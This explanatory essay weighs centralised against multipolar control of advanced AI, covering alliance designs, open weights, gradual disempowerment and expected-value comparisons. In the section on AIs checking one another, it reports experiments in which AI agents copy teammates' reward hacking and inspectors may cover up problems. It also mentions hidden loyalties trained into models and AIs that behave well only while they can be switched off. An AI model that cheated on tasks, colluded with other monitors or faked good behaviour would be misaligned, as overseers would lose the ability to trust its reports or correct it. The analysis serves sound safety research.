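Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an alliance in unusual detail. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could therefore block any decision, and any four of the other founders could block a major one.

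Once the project had AGI, the United States might still seize it, since half of the computers would be on American soil. The plan therefore gives every founding country a switch that can disable the data centres, and splits the encrypted model among the founders so that no country can run it alone. As with Buterin's weekly signatures, a member could also use the switch that protects it from the others to threaten them.

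Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI and a share of the profits if they stopped training the most advanced models. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China could accept this offer, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would also pay for training runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. This could bring AGI sooner, a tradeoff the plan makes for control over when to stop. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, describes increased hesitation about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

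Bostrom thinks the world will probably end up with a singleton, but in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) he proposes something much closer to the present arrangement. He suggests leaving AGI to one or more companies that people and governments all over the world can invest in. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Foreign rivals would have something to lose if the venture failed, and powerful shareholders everywhere would resist anyone who tried to confiscate it. Bostrom prefers property law to a new institution because property law has been tested for centuries.

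Bostrom argues this would also be fairer than nationalisation. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8% even if every American had an equal stake. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, that comes to 0.96. He estimates that share ownership is also extremely unequal but slightly less so, with a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92.

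This compares shares of the profits, but voting power could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders' shares were 1% of the total, they would carry 91% of the votes. Property law also depends on courts that can enforce their judgments, and a company with superintelligence might be able to ignore those judgments. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several would be better. One company would end the race between firms but would be harder to restrain.

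| Arrangement | Racing | Theft of the AI | Misuse by its controllers | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American government project | Ends at home, but may intensify with China | Best defences, most tempting target | Few outsiders could detect or stop it | Highest |
| Allied or international project | Ends among members, but outsiders may race | More sites and staff to protect | Members can block each other on major decisions | High, but shared |
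| Several companies | Continues unless regulators or the firms restrain it | Weaker defences unless governments impose standards | Rivals can detect and expose it | Lowest, unless one company pulls far ahead |
| One company with shareholders worldwide | Ends among firms in the host country | Similar to a national project if the government helps | Shareholders and regulators can object | High, though many people share the profits |

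How much these differences matter depends on what AGI can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence to be able to disarm everyone else. The second expects people to lose control of it, no matter who builds it. The third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power. The first camp has good reason to care who sits on the project's board. For the second, every arrangement in the table is dangerous unless it can stop development. For the third, a monopoly would sacrifice competition for very little safety.

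### How could many AIs fail without a takeover?

A world of many AI systems could go badly even if no project or machine ever seized control. In one story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch, companies begin using AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants do better when nobody intervenes, and companies that let them run everything grow faster. These automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until together they can produce everything they need without human workers or customers.

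The companies in the story keep expanding production, and their trade becomes too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. Shareholders and governments are slow to object because they are getting richer. Eventually, without anyone ordering an attack on people, the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch emphasises that shutting down one company wouldn't help, because another would take its place. This is value erosion again, with companies as the competitors. If fully automated firms grow at 10% a year and firms that keep people in charge grow at 8%, the human-run firms' share falls from half to about 14% in a century.

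Paul Christiano objected that the story depends on AI systems that don't really serve their owners. An AI that was trying to help a shareholder would warn them of the danger long before the oxygen ran out. This is a good objection to the ending, since almost all shareholders would act on that warning to save their own lives, but it is less convincing about the earlier stages. A loyal AI might warn its owner then that automation was weakening everyone's position, but also that an owner who stopped automating alone would go bankrupt.

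Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the argument more general in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions couldn't operate without people. Employers need workers, who are also customers. Culture spreads through human minds, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend not to spread far. As Ball also argues, rulers need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

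When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. If they earn a smaller share of income, they have less money to spend on politics. Companies that depend on AI can then lobby for rules that favour it, while AI systems write a growing share of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues fear that human influence might shrink until nobody could recover it, even if people could still vote and own property and no AI system plotted against them.

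While people still have power, they could tax automated companies, give every citizen a share in them, or reserve certain decisions for elected officials. A country that did this alone could fall behind others, which is an argument for coordination between countries and perhaps for central control. But central control could also leave people powerless, and more directly, because a single authority with AI workers and soldiers would not need its people.

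### Can AIs check one another?

Many plans for a world of several AIs rely on the AIs to police each other. This works well if they fail independently. For example, if three AI inspectors review a piece of work and each has a 2% chance of covering up a problem, the chance that all three do so is eight in a million.

Experiments by Sumer Vaid suggest that AI agents working together may not fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The experiments used about 20,000 agents running on six leading models, and Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting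 the cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had learned to cheat also did so on new tasks.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If inspectors were as easily influenced, the calculation above would change a great deal. For example, three inspectors might work one after another, each seeing what the last one did. If the first covers up a problem 2% of the time, and each of the others follows a bad example 44% of the time, all three fail in about 0.4% of cases, nearly 500 times as often as if they were independent.

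These agents were teammates doing tasks, and inspectors whose job is to catch cheating might behave differently. Still, the results are a bad sign for systems in which AIs both work together and watch each other. Catching an agent that cheats isn't enough if other agents can see the cheating and copy it. Designers could stop inspectors from seeing each other's work until they have all reported, and could remove agents that had been exposed to cheating. Having many owners would help if it kept the AIs apart, but not if the AIs all worked in one large network.

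### The dispute over open weights

The most practical version of the question is whether developers should publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), a step that nobody can reverse.

*Plural AI*, by the technologist Ramez Naam (2026), makes one of the fullest cases for spreading AI widely. Naam compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church had to control the presses because they could spread serious evils, and Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church's power. Naam, whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, regards concentrated power as the greatest danger. He thinks that several competing companies are much safer than one, and that open models make a monopoly even harder to establish.

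Naam also thinks that openness protects people, because a hospital or a water company can use an open model to find security flaws in its own software without asking anyone's permission. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt faster, but thinks defenders will have the advantage in software in the long run. Many current attackers trick closed models into helping them instead of using open ones.

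Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power can use the same models to hold off small groups of criminals. Keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, he argued, because spies can steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He wrote that it would mainly deprive small companies and universities of the models. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

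Anthropic's practice reflects the opposite view. The company keeps the weights of its Claude models secret, and in May 2025 it tightened security around a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A company that runs its model itself can block dangerous questions, watch for suspicious users and correct mistakes, but it loses these controls once the weights are public. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. People can also trick closed models, but this weakens the argument only slightly because the company can fix the weakness afterwards.

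The disagreement is largely about whether defenders or attackers gain more. Open models lag the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months. If companies give defenders early access to a closed model, hospitals and banks can repair their software before attackers have an equally good open one. That makes Naam's argument fairly strong for computer security, provided that defenders use the time. It is weaker for biology, because a new vaccine can take longer than this lag to reach everyone, and the large institutions in Zuckerberg's argument can't use their extra computing power to undo an infection. Buterin's defensive technologies might eventually narrow this difference, but someone could release a dangerous model before those technologies are ready.

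Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want control, because the fear of runaway AI rests on hypothetical arguments, while tyranny has a long record. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. But society might get evidence of that risk only after someone had released the model, and a release can't be reversed. It would be more cautious to publish a model's weights only after testers had looked for such dangers and found none, though that would give whoever runs the tests a lot of power.

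According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives warned in a report on 20 November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

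This argument is about who makes the models, and it would lead to more open weights. It has some merit, because a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and users can't easily find it by inspecting the weights. But the same is true of American models, open or closed. If each great power promotes its own open models to avoid depending on the other's, both will find it harder to withhold a model for safety reasons.

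### Should people hand over decisions?

All these proposals assume that people will want to stay in charge of AI. In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether people should. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

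Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

If an AI could diagnose illness or prevent wars much more reliably than any person, more people would die if humans insisted on making those decisions themselves. A wise AI might also wield great power without abusing it, which no human ruler has done. But people would have to know that the AI was wise before they gave it that power, and they can't yet verify an AI's values well enough to be sure. Before the handover, an AI that had learned to behave well only while people could still switch it off would look the same as a wise one.

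Amodei's distinction is useful for a single decision but harder to apply as decisions accumulate. Letting an AI approve loans, plan police patrols or draft budgets is delegating a task each time, but together these tasks are much of what a government does. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could hand over control this way without ever voting to. They could keep the ability to take it back by handing over one kind of decision at a time, using systems from different suppliers, and keeping enough people in practice to resume the work. That would be expensive, and a competitor who didn't do it would have an advantage.

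## How should the two dangers be weighed against each other?

A rough comparison of the two dangers needs only three guesses. Let *c* be the chance that central control ends in permanent failure, such as a tyranny that never falls. Let *d* be the chance that a world of many powers ends in devastation, and *e* the share of the future's value that competition destroys if it doesn't. A good future counts as 1, and a failed or devastated one as 0. Central control is then better when

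1 − *c* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*).

If *d* is 10% and *e* is 20%, a world with many powers has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Central control is then better if its chance of permanent failure is below 28%.

That limit assumes a permanent tyranny is no worse than a dead planet. If tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, it counts as −1, central control is worth 1 − 2*c*, and the limit falls to 14%. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a personal estimate, from draft work, that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. By that estimate, a tyranny with as much suffering as a good future has happiness would count as −4 to −10, and the limit would fall to between 5.6% and 2.5%.

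The other two guesses matter just as much:

| Chance of devastation (*d*) | Share lost to competition (*e*) | Limit on *c* if tyranny counts as 0 | Limit if it counts as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 14% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Nobody has good figures for these risks. Caplan puts the chance of a thousand-year world tyranny at 5% overall and 25% if the world unites. The 25% figure is just under the 28% limit and well over the 14% one. For *e*, Assadi's lower bound covers only how likely competition is to shape the future, so how much would be lost is still a guess. A 40% chance of losing half would make *e* 20%.

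The formula also leaves out the risk of trying to establish central control. If the attempt to unite the world has a 10% chance of causing a devastating war, the limit on *c* falls from 28% to 20%. If that chance is above 28%, even a perfect world government isn't worth attempting. Stagnation has a similar effect. If an authority avoids tyranny but makes the future 10% worse, the limit is also 20%. But many powers can end in permanent tyranny too, as Orwell's three superstates did, and the formula doesn't count that either.

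It also compares only two extremes. An authority that controlled a few weapons and nothing else might remove most of *d* while keeping *c* small.

Expected value may be the wrong tool for weighing the two dangers. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined, because extreme outcomes can have probabilities for which no average exists. Anyone who ranked options by expected value alone would then have to say that no real option is ever better than another. Wilkinson considers this result absurd for such views, so it is a reason to distrust precise expected-value estimates but not to stop comparing options.

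### Does preventing catastrophe come first?

Under Bostrom's simpler rule, *maxipok*, people who want to do good for everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A permanent world tyranny would count as such a catastrophe, so the rule doesn't automatically favour central control. But it doesn't account for permanent losses that aren't drastic.

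In an example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would cut this risk to zero, but it would also be permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% worse. The expected value of the future is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it, yet Bostrom's rule favours the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

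Bostrom's rule would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. He has suggested that they might be, because any sufficiently good civilisation may gradually find its way to the best course. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. Futures might also divide this way if there were a limit to how good a future can be and any decent future came close to it. But bad futures would still differ enormously, because there is no obvious limit to how much suffering they could contain.

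The best use of resources might also be a thousand times better than any likely alternative, in which case only a civilisation devoted to it would achieve much. Forethought is undecided about this, but points out that different groups may control different parts of space. If a third of the galaxies went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

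MacAskill, who works at Forethought, makes the broader case with a formula much like the one above, in which the value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future is if we survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one, figures MacAskill describes as close to his own views. Removing every risk to survival would add two percentage points of the possible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 points, or 36 times as much.

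These inputs are uncertain. Writing Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* led MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse to revise their views significantly. According to the paper, MacAskill had earlier put the value of the future, given survival, below 1%. He also concedes that improving good futures may be much harder than preventing catastrophes, and calls this the strongest argument against his position.

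If he is even roughly right, a world authority could do harm without being a tyranny. An authority that removed the whole 20% risk would still do more harm than good if it made surviving futures more than a fifth worse. If the future is on course to be a tenth as good as it could be, an authority that made today's arrangements permanent would give up the other nine-tenths.

Bostrom's rule does have a practical advantage, because rival governments might all agree not to end the world but would quarrel over whose values to adopt if they tried to improve humanity's values. The world-government example also assumes that somebody can tell a 5% loss from a 0.5% loss, and at 0.5% the government would be the better choice. The rule seems fairly safe for reversible measures such as vaccine stockpiles, and least safe when the remedy is permanent.

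### Ten societies or one

Imagine that any society has an even chance of ending up with good values. If ten independent societies each hold a tenth of the world's resources, five of them will end up with good values on average. If value simply adds up, this arrangement and a single world society both have an expected value of half the maximum. But the single society has a 50% chance of failing completely, while the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand.

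Many people would prefer the safer arrangement even though the averages are equal. In informal polls by Forethought, people generally refused a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though they may simply not want to die. Variety also has a higher average if the first resources in good hands add more value than later ones. For example, if value grows with the square root of the resources in good hands, a tenth of the resources yields almost a third of the value, and the ten societies are worth about 0.70. For someone who only wants as many good lives as possible, the averages stay equal.

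Learning from one another could help every society. If each society that went wrong had an even chance of copying one that went right, the ten would be worth about 0.75. But societies also copy whatever is rich, powerful or fashionable. If they all adopt the same ideas before anyone can tell which are good, they will succeed or fail together, as a single society would.

Conquest could wipe out the benefit. If one of the ten eventually takes over the rest, and good values don't affect which one wins, the average goes back to 0.5 and so does the chance of complete failure. If ruthless societies are better at conquest, the average falls further. With five good societies and five bad ones, and each bad one twice as likely to win as each good one, a good one wins only a third of the time. So variety is worth most when societies can learn from each other but can't conquer each other.

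Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models the same question with individual people in place of societies. After advanced AI arrives, some number of people share power and divide up space by auction. Most are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies. A rare few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill those galaxies with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals", who are also rare, want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as keeping them untouched. Since the easygoers don't bid for distant space, the bodhisattvas and rivals split it, and in the model the future's value equals the bodhisattvas' share.

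If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a small ruling group will almost certainly contain neither. The table shows how the average outcome improves as more people share power. In the last column, one person in a million is also a "destroyer", and a single destroyer would ruin everything.

| People sharing power | Average share of possible value | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
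| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought estimates that the best number of people to hold power is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen humans. It suspects the true figure is higher, partly because the model ignores fairness and the kind of person who tends to win a coup. It also thinks a lone destroyer probably couldn't do so much damage, though one of Bostrom's black balls would change that.

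Even 10,000 people are only about one in 800,000 of the world's population. The model is therefore a strong argument against a takeover by a small group, but it doesn't show how many governments there should be. A world authority that gave every citizen a share of space would have far more varied powerholders than five dictatorships would. Somebody also has to enforce the auction's results.

### Trade and threats

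The bodhisattvas in that model do well because they want things that others will give up for little in return. Philosophers call this kind of exchange *moral trade*. Forethought gives an example in which Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Likewise, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who cared a great deal could pay the others to treat those minds well.

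Trade can also produce something that serves two moralities at once. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half the resources. Working alone, each group achieves 50% of what it could with all the resources. If they pool their resources to build a society whose members are both blissful and wise, and it is 90% as good by each standard as a specialised society of the same size, both groups get 90%. But if it is only 40% as good, they do better apart.

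People with similar aims may have less to trade than people with very different ones. Two believers who want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods can't both use the same resources, but either could probably strike a bargain with an environmentalist. Forethought thinks the gains from trade will be small if most groups want as much of the universe as possible for their own particular purpose. Great wealth may make such groups more common, since people who have everything they want for themselves may turn to aims that could use up whole galaxies.

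Even groups like these might pool resources for something all of them value slightly. If each person values a dollar spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on their own cause, pooling is worthwhile once at least a thousand people join. But each person would still prefer that the others paid, so pooling requires a government or a very large binding contract.

Independent groups can also threaten each other. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care, Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. If Bob refuses, the animals may suffer, but if he gives in, Alice gains resources by making threats. People with good values may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to make threats themselves. Even a few threats could do enormous damage if carried out. If groups use 5% of all resources to carry out threats and the rest for good,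 and each unit used for harm cancels the good from ten units, the future keeps only 45% of the value it could have had, and at about 9% it keeps none.

Forethought says that it hasn't looked deeply into the problem of threats, and that little has been published on it, partly because spreading the ideas may make threats more likely. It isn't sure that all the groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. If only a common authority could prevent threats, moral trade would support pluralism under a central enforcer much more strongly than a world without one.

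Central control can block trade as well. A small ruling group may include nobody with the right values, so nobody would trade to promote them. A democratic world government might ban things that a minority prizes but most voters don't care about. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who values only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

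### Keeping the ability to change course

People who don't know which danger is greater have a reason to postpone permanent decisions. Forethought suggests that major treaties, such as those on space or the rights of digital minds, should lapse unless governments renew them. It also suggests that governments should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space.

The first formula can also be used to value waiting. Suppose many powers are still worth 0.72, and the chance that central control fails permanently is equally likely to be 15% or 35%. The average is 25%, so central control today is worth 0.75 and looks like the better choice. But if people could learn the true figure by waiting, they would choose central control at 15% and many powers at 35%. Waiting is then worth the average of 0.85 and 0.72, or about 0.79.

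Waiting is risky because devastation may come first. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of devastation during the wait is below about 8%. The example assumes a 10% chance over all time, so waiting is usually right here, but it would be wrong if nearly all the danger fell within the next few decades. The calculation also assumes that people will learn something while they wait. Nobody can observe how often world governments fail, although smaller unions may give some idea. One country may also create a singleton while the others wait.

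Central control and competition can both make permanent changes. A singleton may never dissolve, while a world of many powers can still unite later, which seems to favor pluralism. But competition also let farmers displace foragers, who couldn't get their land back, and no later reform can undo an extinction. Space settlement could be the largest case of permanent change. Forethought thinks it plausible that star systems will be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them forever. A free race to settle space might then leave some regions permanently under tyrants. A temporary authority that kept everyone at home until people had agreed on how to divide space would leave more options open.

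Such an authority would have to be temporary, and rulers are good at extending their terms. Forethought describes a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to rule for another twenty, and during those twenty years gets AGI, which makes the rule permanent. Reversibility therefore counts heavily against a permanent world government, but it can favour a limited authority with an expiry date, provided someone outside that authority is strong enough to enforce the date.

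MacAskill wants the world to aim for *viatopia*, his term for a condition from which society can find its way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would plausibly have a very low risk of existential catastrophe, many flourishing moral viewpoints, many possible futures still open, and careful decisions on major questions. This describes what people should preserve but doesn't specify how many powers it would take. Keeping the risk low may require more central control than the world has now, while keeping many futures open requires that nobody be able to close them.

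### Who is judging for everyone?

A small number of philosophers, economists and AI researchers have produced most of these estimates. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that such a narrow group shouldn't judge on behalf of humanity. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that technology should let people become something better than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that our effects on the distant future matter most. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists hold the second belief. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of an association for transhumanists, who hold the first belief, 90% were men.

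Such values affect the weighing because they determine what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. Under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone content with that future has less to fear from a world government that stagnates, so they would assign a lower *c*. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would count even a kind and competent world ruler as a partial failure.

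Toby Ord has proposed putting off such disagreements until humanity has made itself safe and can hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can make the world safe without taking sides, because people must first decide which futures are dystopias and how much freedom to give up for protection. Since almost everyone can agree that extinction would be bad, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study its causes separately from the question of what an ideal future would be.

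They also warn that fear of disaster can itself concentrate power. In the formula, this means that warnings about *d* may raise *c*. Almost any measure can seem proportionate if the feared disaster is the end of humanity. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parts of it became a basis for mass surveillance. A study they cite found that natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

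Cremer and Kemp would rather have citizens' assemblies, surveys and a more varied group of researchers decide which risks are worth taking. They cite research in which diverse groups solved problems better than more uniform groups with more accurate members. They also think people should consider stopping some dangerous technologies. They point to a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed the research.

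Their objection is persuasive about who has the right to decide, but democracy doesn't remove the dilemma. If one country's assembly votes to ban a technology and another's votes to build it, either the ban fails or somebody overrules the second country. A binding global vote would need a world authority to enforce it. People who aren't born yet have the most at stake, but they can't take part in any of these votes.

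### What a survey of experts found

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, two of which resemble the dangers compared here. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then change their minds. For each risk in their own field, they estimated the chance of harm at five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

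| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |

The experts' average estimates of the two risks under current practices are too close to rank. They expected precautions to cut the risk from competition by more than half and the risk from concentrated power by about two-fifths. One expert thought concentrated power was harder to reverse because the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it.

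Using these numbers for *c* and *d* would be a mistake. "Power centralisation" meant that AI concentrates power and wealth in certain groups, which falls far short of a world government. "Competitive dynamics" meant that developers or states race and release unsafe systems, and didn't cover the slow erosion of values. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion (about a thousandth of annual world output) or the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule, so two experts who gave the same answer may have had very different events in mind.

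The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some had volunteered, and of the 826 people the researchers are known to have invited, 163 completed the survey. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, though this is a much narrower question. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.
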